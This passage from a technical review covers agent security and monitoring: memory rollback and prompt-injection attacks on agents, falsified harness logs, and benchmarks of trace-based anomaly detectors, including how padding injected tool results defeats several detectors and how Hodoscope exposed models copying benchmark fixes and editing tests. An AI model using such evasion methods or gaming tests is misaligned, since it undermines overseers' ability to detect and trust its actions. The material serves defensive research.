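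Three of the other defences failed against the changed description largely because they do not guard tool descriptions, where the instruction was hidden. MemLineage and A-MemGuard protect memory, and Tool Result Parsing filters the results of tool calls, so the test is little evidence of how well they work for those purposes. MemLineage and A-MemGuard also leaked more often than the original harness, but each ran from its own code, so the counts do not show that either made the agent more vulnerable. Jin and colleagues used a third party's version of MemLineage because the official code was not public.

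Ten trials give only a rough estimate of how often a model obeys a hidden instruction. Five leaks in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The small sample matters less for the hash check, because a changed file produces a different digest every time and repeating the same attack adds little information. Varying the attacks is more informative, so Jin and colleagues also tried 14 attacks on the protocol itself, such as impersonating the ledger service, crashing the guard mid-update and tampering with its stored records. None of the 140 attempts succeeded. However, Jin and colleagues chose these attacks themselves, and an independent team might try others they did not consider.

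### Why a rollback passes inspection

Content inspection looks for suspicious text reaching the agent, but a restored state contains none because it was once the correct state. Suppose a company's paper supplier reports that criminals have taken over its account ending 4471, and a clerk approves a new account in the invoice agent's supplier memory. If an attacker then restores last week's copy of that memory, the agent will send the next payment to the criminals, even though the copy contains only genuine entries written by the company.

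Signatures and stored digests fail for a related reason. MemLineage signs each memory entry, but entries restored from last week still have valid signatures. Tool pinning stores its approved digests beside the state, so the rollback restored them too. A-MemGuard prevented three leaks only because its model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task and returned no memory.

A behavioural detector could also miss this attack, although Jin and colleagues did not test one. Payments to the account ending 4471 would be among the most ordinary events in a baseline built from the previous year. To flag the payment as unusual, the detector would need a record that the company had stopped using the account, and the memory that the attacker had rolled back would not contain one.

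Logs have the same weakness. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genomes, points out that if someone cuts off the end of a hash chain, the remainder is still a valid chain. A verifier can detect the cut only if the latest digest or the number of entries is also stored outside the log. In the system's current release, the same administrator controls both the log and the verifier.

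The protection therefore depends on who holds the latest digest. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on harnesses that limit what an agent can spend, compares several places to keep it. A digest shown in an operator's terminal is weak evidence, and one in an append-only build log is better. The paper's preferred option is a digest countersigned by a service that the agent's run cannot reach. ElephantAgent's ledger is of this last kind.

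### Injected text that enters with a valid digest

Jin and colleagues next attacked the agent through its normal workflow. The agent had to read a security notice from an outside service before reporting on a piece of code. The attacker controlled that service and added an instruction that would make the agent disclose its work. The attack counted as successful if the instruction stayed in the agent's stored state, where it could influence later sessions.

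The instruction stayed in place in all ten trials on the original harness, and ElephantAgent also accepted it in all ten. Each session contained five state changes, and the guard committed all five, including the third, which introduced the instruction. This is correct under the protocol's definition because the text arrived as an ordinary tool result.

In a variation, the notice was a local file in the agent's workspace, outside the hashed part of the state. The attacker rewrote that file out of band, between two requests. Every continuity check passed in all ten trials because no protected component had changed. When the agent later opened the file, the instruction again entered the transcript at the third step, and the guard recorded it with a valid digest as an in-band change.

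To find the injected text, Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit the recorded history. The guard first checked each record's signature and digest to confirm that nobody had edited the history. The researchers then asked the model whether any retrieved content contained an instruction that departed from the intended ones, and at which step it first appeared. The model flagged the third step in all 20 attacked sessions and nothing in the 10 clean ones.

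These results are encouraging but come from a small, easy test. An auditor that missed 10% of such attacks would still find all 20 about 12% of the time. One that wrongly flagged 20% of clean sessions would still have an 11% chance of flagging none of ten. In all 20 attacked sessions, the same kind of instruction entered at the same step of a five-step history. The auditor was set up to look for that sort of content, and the attacker did not try to disguise it or spread it over several sessions. A harmful instruction written as an ordinary supplier note would be harder to detect.

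The auditor read the content of the history and judged whether an instruction belonged there, also without using a behavioural baseline. It was tested only on injections and would probably miss a rollback, because the old policy was a genuine instruction from the company. The continuity check caught the rollbacks but accepted the injected text, which the auditor found.

After the audit, the user could restore the last clean state. All ten recoveries from the first version of the attack returned the agent to step 2, as did those from the rewritten file. Each took about 1.8 seconds, mostly to re-attest the ledger service. The protocol also closed the old ledger with a final entry that no state can match, so an attacker cannot restore the poisoned state later.

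Recovery removes everything recorded after the chosen step. If the invoice agent had saved a thief's account on Monday and nobody noticed until Friday, restoring the state from before then would also delete its notes on the week's payments. Jin and colleagues say that the user can re-apply legitimate changes and that regular audits may be necessary to keep the loss small. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that a restored agent may also repeat a payment or regain a withdrawn permission unless the system tracks which actions it cannot undo. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

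### A hash chain over a false log

The auditor's success depended on a truthful history. ElephantAgent runs the harness in protected hardware to prevent anyone from falsifying that history, but most agents have no such protection. In an experiment from the *Hearsay* preprint by Dai and colleagues, a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 false logs, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Zhao and colleagues, who distinguish an unaltered log from a complete one, cite this experiment under the preprint's earlier subtitle.

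Dai and colleagues compared the harness's log with the outside log for the falsified runs of aider described earlier, 14 with a missing reply and 14 with an invented sentence. The outside log has one part for the harness's traffic with the model and another for its actions on its surroundings, because a harness needs both to work. The researchers counted anything in the outside log that the harness's log lacked as an omission, which identified all 14 missing replies. They counted anything found only in the harness's log as an invention or alteration, which identified all 14 false sentences.

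The two language models that could not tell incomplete logs from honest ones flagged logs with invented sentences more often than incomplete logs. One flagged all 14 logs with invented sentences and the other flagged 11. Both also flagged honest logs, and the second flagged them just as often as the logs with invented sentences.

The 28-run experiment was the easiest of Dai and colleagues' tests, since they knew in advance which statements were false and used one harness on short tasks. In another test, the comparison found 109 alterations in 115 altered logs, which came from runs with a different model and covered five log formats. Its false-alarm rate in this test is less certain, because it has to ignore text that the harness legitimately adds, and Dai and colleagues extended their list of such exceptions after seeing the logs. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs with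 the original list and one with the extended list. The test with all rules fixed in advance raised no false alarms and is better evidence of the false-alarm rate.

A model was also given the comparison rules and asked to insert 100 false entries without being detected. It succeeded 35 times, always by repeating a genuine sentence from the same log, because the comparison checked only whether a sentence appeared in the outside record, not how often. A stricter rule that counted each genuine sentence only once caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also raised 2 false alarms on 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

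Tampering is harder to detect when the harness also deceives the model. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed the output of any failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The record of model traffic then matched the log because both contained the same false result. The other part of the outside log had recorded the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. It exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. For the invoice agent, the equivalent of the exit code would be the bank's confirmation of each payment.

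Such second records are rare. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

### Harm from stale information and harm that remains

Even an accurate record can mislead an agent if the situation has since changed. The invoice agent might look up a purchase order, wait an hour for a clerk's answer and then pay, even though the buyer cancelled the order in the meantime. The transcript correctly records what the agent read, so its digest matches.

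*TRAP* (2026) tests what happens when an agent receives an old tool result again after its surroundings have changed. Telling the agent that someone had withdrawn an authorisation reduced the resulting errors but did not remove them. Three technical checks removed all errors in the cases tested. The first ties each result to the call that produced it and blocks the replay before the agent sees it. The second allows each result to authorise only one action. The third attaches a version number to the object a result describes and rejects an action based on an older version. Checking only that a result concerned the right object was not enough, because a repeated result about that object still passed, so one approval of an invoice could authorise two payments.

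In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) measured how much harm outdated information causes when no attacker is involved. They studied models that repair short programs by running tests, reading the results and revising the code. In one task, the program had to shift letters by 4 places. The first version shifted them by 12, and the model corrected it. When the model then received the test report from the faulty version as if it described the current one, it changed the 4 back to 12.

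To measure this effect, they started from correct programs for 27 tasks and gave the model one of five kinds of report before asking it to continue. The prompt allowed the model to leave the code unchanged. They ran each combination of task and report five times, giving 135 cases per kind of report, and repeated this for the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how many correct programs the model broke.

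| Report given with the correct program | 7-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Current result, pass or fail only | 0 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Current result with details | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| No report | 0 of 135 | 10 of 135 |
| Neutral text as long as a failure report | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |
| Detailed report from the earlier faulty program | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |
| All cases | 19 of 675 | 69 of 675 |

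The larger model broke a share of programs 22 percentage points higher with the outdated report than with a current, detailed one, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of this gap has little to do with outdated content, because neutral text of the same length also led the model to break 17 correct programs. The outdated report led it to break 34, but the difference between the two counts was not significant after the same correction.

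The remedy for outdated test reports is to store each one with separate digests of the code it describes and the tests that produced it. Before using a report, the harness compares its code digest with that of the current code. If they differ, the harness must rerun the tests, leave the code alone or ask for help. When Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded cases under this rule, it intercepted every harmful revision that followed an outdated report, 12 by the smaller model and 34 by the larger one.

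That left 7 broken programs from the smaller model and 35 from the larger one, for which the report was current, absent or neutral. A second rule required the model to choose explicitly between keeping the code, supplying a new version and asking for help. It prevented five more failures by the smaller model and two by the larger one. The smaller model's five were replies that declared the work finished but contained no code, which the experiment had counted as broken programs. Together, the two rules reduced the total from 19 to 2 for the smaller model and from 69 to 33 for the larger one.

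In the remaining 33 cases, the larger model received no outdated report and gave a valid answer, but the answer broke a working program. Comparing digests cannot prevent this, because nothing is wrong with the state or the report. Testing each new version before accepting it worked much better. In the replay, an extra set of tests blocked all 19 failures by the smaller model and missed only two by the larger one. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be checking each payment against the order before sending the money.

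The split between the two sources of harm does not show how common each is in ordinary use, because Gao and colleagues deliberately supplied an outdated report in one case out of five. A replay also cannot show what the model would have done next. If the harness reran the tests after a mismatch, the model would receive a current report and might still break the program, as the larger model did in 4 of 135 cases.

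In a live trial with the smaller model, the combined safeguards reduced the number of correct programs the model broke from 13 of 135 to none, but all 13 came from three tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The safeguards also reduced successful repairs of faulty programs from 100 of 135 to 93. In a separate experiment on 24 bugs from real software projects, tying reports to the current code had no detectable effect on its own, but the agents completed too few repairs to detect a small effect.

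Gao and colleagues later released StateSeal, a program that applies these rules to existing coding agents. It passed all 35 tests in which they introduced a fault, such as an old report or a changed file. Those tests confirm that StateSeal enforces its rules, but the repair experiments did not use it. Gao and colleagues caution that the experiments on short programs used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and that much larger models may respond differently to an outdated report.

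## Benchmark tests of detectors that read action traces

Some harmful actions leave every state hash unchanged, so catching them requires examining what the agent did. The best detectors that read action traces reach F1 scores above 0.9 in published tests. In most of those tests, researchers created the anomalies themselves, so the scores are at best a rough guide to performance on a deployed agent.

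### A worked score for one payment

The simplest such detector uses the score introduced earlier, based on how often one tool call followed another. In 20 of its 1,000 past payments, the invoice agent went from *find_order* to *ask_clerk* and then to *read_supplier*. In the other 980, it went straight from *find_order* to *read_supplier*. In all 1,000, *read_inbox* led to *find_order*, *read_supplier* to *schedule_payment*, and *schedule_payment* to *write_note*.

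A common way to give unseen calls a small probability is to add one to the count of every possible next call. With six tools, the probability that call *b* follows call *a* is then

*p*(*b* | *a*) = (*n*ₐᵦ + 1) / (*n*ₐ + 6)

where *n*ₐᵦ is the number of times *b* followed *a*, and *n*ₐ is the number of times any call followed *a*. The score of a trace is the sum of its steps' surprises, −log₂ *p*, in bits. An ordinary payment scores 0.06 bits. A payment above €5,000 scores 5.9 because it includes a question to the clerk. With a threshold of 8 bits, all 1,000 past payments pass.

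Suppose the agent now receives an invoice for €6,800, finds the order and asks the clerk. The clerk replies that the buyer has just issued a revised order. The agent looks up the order again, confirms that it matches the invoice and pays.

| Step | Past cases | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *read_inbox* → *find_order* | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.007 |
| *find_order* → *ask_clerk* | 20 of 1,000 | 0.021 | 5.582 |
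| *ask_clerk* → *find_order* | 0 of 20 | 0.038 | 4.700 |
| *find_order* → *read_supplier* | 980 of 1,000 | 0.975 | 0.036 |
| *read_supplier* → *schedule_payment* | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.007 |
| *schedule_payment* → *write_note* | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.007 |
| Total | | | 10.339 |

The total is above 8, so the detector flags a payment that the agent handled correctly. Any threshold high enough to pass this payment would also pass one where the agent skipped *find_order* and paid an invoice without any order, because that trace would score only 10.0. A payment to a thief's account already in the supplier memory would follow the usual five calls and score only 0.06.

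### Checking order and content

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks the order and content of tool calls. It reads the log of a gateway, a server that all the agent's tool calls pass through. The log contains the inputs, outputs and order of the calls, so the detector doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

TraceAegis builds its profile from normal traces. An algorithm first sorts the tools into levels by where they appear, putting tools whose order can vary on the same level. One test used a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms, recommends departments and fetches each department's checklist. The 18 departments' tools share a level because the agent may fetch either the orthopaedic or the psychiatric checklist first for a patient with ankle pain and anxiety. TraceAegis then splits each trace into units with one tool per level,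 so this patient's trace becomes an orthopaedic unit and a psychiatric unit.

A language model turns each unit into a rule that links an action, such as a referral to orthopaedics, to its conditions, such as knee pain. It then merges the rules for units with the same sequence of tools. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule accepts either complaint.

When a new trace arrives, the order check flags any unit whose sequence is not in the profile. If every sequence is in the profile, a language model does the content check, comparing the unit's conditions with the rule and flagging the trace if they do not match. The detector has no numerical score or threshold to adjust. For the invoice agent, a payment without *find_order* would fail the order check. A payment to an account that differs from the supplier memory could fail the content check if the language model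 had included the account in its rule. The proper payment after the revised order would probably fail the order check too, because its sequence is new.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. In half of the abnormal traces, an improper request or a malicious tool response led to a new sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain sent to psychiatry.

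With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 on the clinic agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent. The same model without TraceAegis reached 0.850 and 0.842. The published scores are consistent with a test set of about 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces per agent. With a test set of that size, TraceAegis's false-positive rate would be about 3% on the clinic agent and 7% on the purchasing agent.

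The order check did better than the content check on the purchasing agent. With each of five language models, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content. Both agents follow a fixed workflow, which makes a change of order easy to detect. An agent that plans its own work would produce many more harmless new sequences.

When traces were not split into units, the rules for different departments became mixed, and the F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756.

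In another test, a technology company's security team attacked an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. Liu, Ruan and colleagues call this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is the recall. They give no false-positive rate for the test, and no running time.

### Why averaging hides one bad step

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) reports two attempts that worked poorly before the final design. All three versions use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. The first version averaged the embeddings of a trace's steps and applied standard methods for finding outliers, the best of which had an F1 of 0.69.

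Averaging makes a single bad step harder to detect, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each embedding is a single number, normal steps vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a bad step has the value 5. On its own, the bad step is 5 standard deviations from the centre and easy to detect. In a trace of 16 steps, it moves the average by 5/16, or 0.31. The averages of normal traces vary with a standard deviation of 1/√16, or 0.25, so the bad trace is 1.25 standard deviations from the centre. About one normal trace in ten lies at least that far out on the same side. In general, averaging over *n* steps reduces a single step's deviation from *k* standard deviations to *k*/√*n*.

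Averaging also discards the order of the steps. An agent that pays an invoice and then looks for the purchase order has the same average as one that looks for it first.

Advani's second version adjusted the embeddings so that each trace lay close to the description of its own task, which raised F1 to about 0.82. However, the method still did not account for the order of actions, and training it on traces in one format made it perform worse on traces in another.

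The final version reads the steps in order with a recurrent network, which updates a list of 128 numbers after each step. Advani trained it on 5,752 good traces, some written as plain-English commands and others as structured tool calls. Training minimises the sum

*L* = *L*(match) + 0.5 · *L*(rebuild)

The matching term compares the distance *d* from a task to its own trace with the distance to another task's trace. It equals max(0, *d*(own) − *d*(other) + 1), so it reaches zero once the task's own trace is closer than the other by at least 1. The rebuilding term measures how accurately a second network can reconstruct the steps from the 128 numbers. The network is trained only on good traces, so an abnormal sequence should be harder to rebuild. Advani chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate set that included artificial anomalies.

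OpenAI's GPT-5 created those anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good traces. For example, it added the step "Search for new applications to download" to a telephone-account task. On a test set of 836 such traces and 1,000 good ones, the detector's F1 was 0.92. Its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.91 imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. On the validation data, the matching term alone reached an F1 of 0.82 and the rebuilding term alone 0.75, so each contributes something the other lacks.

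Long traces remain a weakness because the whole sequence must be represented by 128 numbers, however long it is. F1 fell from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for traces of eleven or more.

The detector took 32 milliseconds per trace on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. The language models Advani tested for comparison took 557 to 892 milliseconds. The difference matters for an agent that must wait for a check before every action, but would hardly matter for one that schedules payments due in 30 days.

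### Locating the faulty step

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the step where the trouble began, because the agent can then return to that point. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find that step. They needed many traces with a known faulty step, so they built a dataset called TrajBench by damaging good traces.

The dataset was built from 34,436 successful traces from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated household work. An error was introduced at one step of each trace, usually somewhere in the middle. A language model then wrote the rest of the trace as if the agent had carried on from the error. For the invoice agent, the number in *find_order* might be changed from 883 to 838, and the model would continue with the wrong order. Because the position of the error is known from the start, nobody has to label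 it by hand.

The errors fall into three categories of roughly equal size. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool. In an inefficient trace, it reaches the right result with unnecessary steps. In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on although the task is impossible or already complete. The process produced 31,742 faulty traces, each paired with its original, for a dataset of 63,484 traces.

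Liu, Zhang and colleagues used these to fine-tune (train further) Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. The detector, TrajAD, reads the task and the agent's thoughts, actions and observations, then writes "normal" or "anomaly" and the number of the first faulty step. On the 10% of traces held back for testing, it had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous traces) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without fine-tuning.

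The gain in locating errors was much larger. TrajAD identified the faulty step in 53.8% of cases, compared with at most 9.1% for the untrained models. To count as correct, an answer had to give the exact step and a description of the error similar to the recorded one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added the second requirement after finding that models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. A score of 53.8% is still low for an agent that automatically undoes its work from the indicated step, because the agent would return to the wrong place almost half the time.

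TrajAD's macro-F1 was higher with 50,000 training traces (85.3%) than with the full set, and a model twice the size scored only 79.0%. The paper reports no running time, but TrajAD has to run a language model of four billion parameters at every check, whereas Trajectory Guard runs a much smaller network.

### Language models as reviewers

A company can also give a trace to a general-purpose language model and ask whether anything is wrong. This needs no baseline from the company's own agent, so what counts as normal depends on the model's general knowledge and the instructions in its prompt.

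Reviewers see different amounts of the trace. ElephantAgent's auditor searched the recorded history for injected instructions. With AlignmentCheck, a published prompt from Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, the reviewer sees the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. The prompt omits tool results, so the reviewer never reads any text that an attacker planted in them.

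The studies of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD all used general-purpose models for comparison. So did *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later project by several of TrajAD's developers. The table gives the specialised detector's F1 in each test and the best F1 that a general-purpose model reached. TraceAegis's F1 is its best with any of the language models, and TrajAD's is from after training on the full dataset.

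| Test | Best general-purpose model | Its F1 | Specialised detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.965 |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | Qwen3-235B | 0.846 | 0.936 |
| Trajectory Guard, artificial anomalies | Gemini Flash 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| TrajAD (macro-F1) | Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.818 |
| OpenClawBench | GPT-5.4 | 0.426 | 0.729 |

These results do not show that specialised detectors are always better than general-purpose models. Gemini outperformed Trajectory Guard but took 603 milliseconds per trace. The general-purpose models in the TrajAD test had at most eight billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

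OpenClawBench looks like the clearest case of a specialised detector outperforming general-purpose models. The detector was Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fine-tuned on labelled traces. It and GPT-5.4 each found 81% of the anomalous traces, but GPT-5.4 flagged 42% of all traces, compared with 18% for the fine-tuned detector. Only 15% of the traces were labelled anomalous.

Much of this gap came from the instructions. The fine-tuned detector had learned from thousands of examples what Liu, Liu and colleagues count as an anomaly, while GPT-5.4 had none. On 300 traces labelled by people, adding a guide to the anomaly categories raised F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 for GPT-5.4, from 0.345 to 0.597 for Kimi-K3, and from 0.303 to 0.704 for MiniMax-M3. A company that uses a language model as a reviewer should therefore describe in detail what it wants flagged.

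The labels behind the main OpenClawBench score also came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They agreed with the human verdict on 280 of 300 traces, or 93.3%, but 275 of those traces were normal, so calling every trace normal would have given 91.7% agreement. A separate check is better evidence because it included many more anomalies, and the labels matched the human consensus on 128 of its 140 traces. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the main test set to choose their training schedule, so the detector's score may be too high.

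Newer models have done well at recognising hijacked agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain injected instructions. AlignmentCheck's AUC, where 1 means perfect separation, was 0.930 with Meta's Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

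The false alarm rate depended on the model and the benchmark. On AgentDojo, Llama flagged 90% of the hijacked traces and 17% of the harmless ones, while Claude flagged 88% and 4%. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of artificial traces, Claude flagged 87% of the hijacked traces and 31% of the others. Abbasi and colleagues note that Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be optimistic.

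### Artificial anomalies and ordinary mistakes

When researchers plant anomalies, a detector may learn to recognise signs of the planting. Abbasi and colleagues found an example in AgentDrift, where a simple detector that counts words reached an AUC of 0.999, partly because the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training traces but only 5% of the attacked ones. This difference came from the templates that produced the data, not from hijacking. On AgentDojo, a rule that searched for five fixed phrases from the attack texts reached an AUC of 0.998, but a real attacker would use other phrases.

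Attackers can control some of these signs. In AgentDrift, attacked traces tend to have shorter tool results, and several detectors relied on this. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected result, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. They did not test whether the longer texts would still deceive an agent. Of the eleven detector evaluations they reviewed, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD, only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

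GPT-5's insertions could leave similar signs in Advani's data. Inserted steps make a trace longer, for example, so length alone could help to identify the faulty ones. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity and responds with tests on two outside collections of attacked or failed runs, where the detector's recall was 86% and 92%. These tests only partly address the risk, because neither collection contains normal traces and a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 100%.

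Liu, Zhang and colleagues had people review 500 TrajBench samples. The reviewers agreed with the labelled error category in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled position in 94.5%. The review confirms that the labels are accurate, but it can't show that agents make such mistakes on their own.

OpenClawBench contains 31,264 traces from real runs by six models, with no planted errors. Checking only the final result would miss the anomalies labelled in 9.3% of the 31,135 runs that completed their task successfully, such as the agent ignoring an error or saving a change before resolving an ambiguity.

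Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, also collected naturally occurring errors by having groups of agents solve simulated escape rooms. The rooms were made up of small problems with known answers, so a program could label each action as right or wrong. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. Ma and colleagues tested 25 detection methods, including language models as reviewers, and found that the methods relied heavily on labelled examples and struggled with subtle errors.

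The anomalies in these benchmarks are mostly ordinary mistakes. TrajBench counts it as an anomaly when a household robot cleans the same object twice, and MAADBench does the same for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. TraceAegis's test combines malicious instructions with simple confusion between hospital departments. A high score on these benchmarks does not show that a detector would recognise a deliberate attack, in which each step may look competent.

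Detecting mistakes is still worthwhile, since an invoice agent that pays €12,400 instead of €1,240 does harm even without an attacker. But a single score combines cases with very different consequences, so an operator deciding whether to rely on a detector would need separate figures for wasted steps, harmful mistakes and attacks.

### Unfamiliar tasks, tools and harnesses

Another concern is that test tasks often resemble the training tasks. TraceAegis was tested on the same two workflows used to build its profiles. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that its method needs labelled templates for each scenario, so a company would need new templates for every new workflow.

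Splitting traces at random can also inflate a detector's score, because traces of the same task can end up in both the training and test sets. Abbasi and colleagues report that *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* found that this raised AUC by up to 25.8 percentage points compared with keeping the tasks separate. In their own experiments on AgentDrift, separating the tasks made no clear difference, probably because the tasks in each domain used the same tools.

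Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested TrajAD on unfamiliar tasks by leaving all household traces out of its training. The detector reached a macro-F1 of 83.1% on those traces, close to the 83.8% it reached when trained with household examples, but its success at locating the error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. Detecting errors therefore seems to transfer to unfamiliar tasks better than locating them. However, the same method produced the errors in every domain, so the detector may have benefited from signs of that method.

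New tools are a bigger problem for detectors that rely on tool names. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names from detectors that had learned to use them. When all names were hidden, the AUC of a recurrent network fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while a simpler detector that used only general features, such as trace length and the number of different tools, stayed at 0.830. The detectors that used tool names lost their advantage once about half of the calls were to unfamiliar tools.

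This was partly because the recurrent network represented every unknown tool by a special symbol that was absent from its training data, so its response to that symbol was arbitrary. Randomly replacing some tool names with the symbol during training raised the AUC with every name hidden to 0.794. If the invoice agent gained a seventh tool, a detector trained without this step might flag every trace that used it.

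Abbasi and colleagues then trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. All five had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Detectors of the same types trained on AgentDojo itself reached 0.74 to 0.996, so the task was learnable. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, labels and method of producing traces, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the drop. It did not test TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard or TrajAD, although one of the five detectors was a reconstruction of another published design.

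A change of model seems to affect some detectors less than others. When Liu, Liu and colleagues left one of the six models out of the training data, their detector's F1 on that model's traces fell from 0.793 to 0.767. The detector looks for signs of carelessness in the text of a trace, such as an ignored error message, and these may be similar whichever model is running.

A baseline built from one agent's habits is likely to be more sensitive. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 345,667 traces and finds stable differences between models after controlling for the task and the harness. Models also differ in the errors they make. In tests by Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 made no planning errors but failed more than half the time at reading clues, while the other four models read them correctly at least 97% of the time. A company that replaces the model behind its invoice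 agent will therefore probably need to rebuild the baseline.

None of these studies runs the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses, so the effect of changing only the harness is unknown. There is reason to expect an effect, because a harness determines how tool calls are written, how errors appear and whether refused calls are logged at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues had to convert their traces to a common format because the layout differed between models even within one harness. Trajectory Guard's results on the two outside collections come closest to such a test, but those collections contain no normal traces, so the results can't show whether the detector was recognising failures or reacting to an unfamiliar format.

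A company can easily check a detector's false-positive rate using its own records. If the detector raised no alarm on 300 harmless traces from the company's agent, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Estimating recall is harder because it requires examples of the misbehaviour the company is trying to prevent.

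## Experiments that compare agents with one another and with their past

Companies have no examples of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet, but comparing agents with one another or with their past can still help find it. If one group of agents often does something that other groups rarely do, or if a group behaves differently than it did last month, a person can look at the difference and judge whether it matters. This requires a suitable group or period for comparison, but no list of forbidden acts.

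### What one group does more than the others

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents. Its motivating case comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software projects. Some agents had found the official fix by running *git log*, a command that lists a project's past changes. When the researchers showed such an action to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

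Hodoscope splits each trace into individual tool calls. A language model summarises each call in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of files and projects. Searches for a function in two unrelated projects therefore get nearly the same summary. The tool then embeds the summaries and uses a standard method called t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions, with similar actions close together.

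The tool then estimates *f*(*p*), the density of each group's actions at every point *p* on the map. For group *g*, it computes

Δ(*p*) = *f*(*p*) for group *g* − the average *f*(*p*) of the other groups

A positive value marks a kind of action that group *g* performs more often than other groups do. These areas appear in red, and a reviewer can click on a point to read the original tool call.

The company might try a new model in its invoice agent. If 3% of the new version's actions change a supplier's bank account, compared with 0.1% of the old version's, that part of the map will stand out. The map cannot show whether the agent is following planted instructions or correcting outdated records, so a person has to read some of the calls.

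Hodoscope's main discovery was that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had been copying the original code in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that was removed from software projects. The benchmark's creators had left the projects' version history in place, and a cluster of commands for reading it stood out on the map for this model. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

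Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that each of these models lost two. Chance variation between runs could explain part of that loss, but it is less likely to explain the result for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost five of the eight tasks it had solved.

The tool also found two exploits that were already known. On SWE-bench, it found a cluster of *git log* commands by iQuest-Coder-V1, although these were only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions. In the other test, Zhong and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 on ordinary tasks and on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. Several separate clusters appeared, including code that handled the tested cases specially and edits to the tests.

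The researchers measured the saving in human effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Hodoscope's order | Same method without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the suspect group's most common kinds of action worked almost as well.

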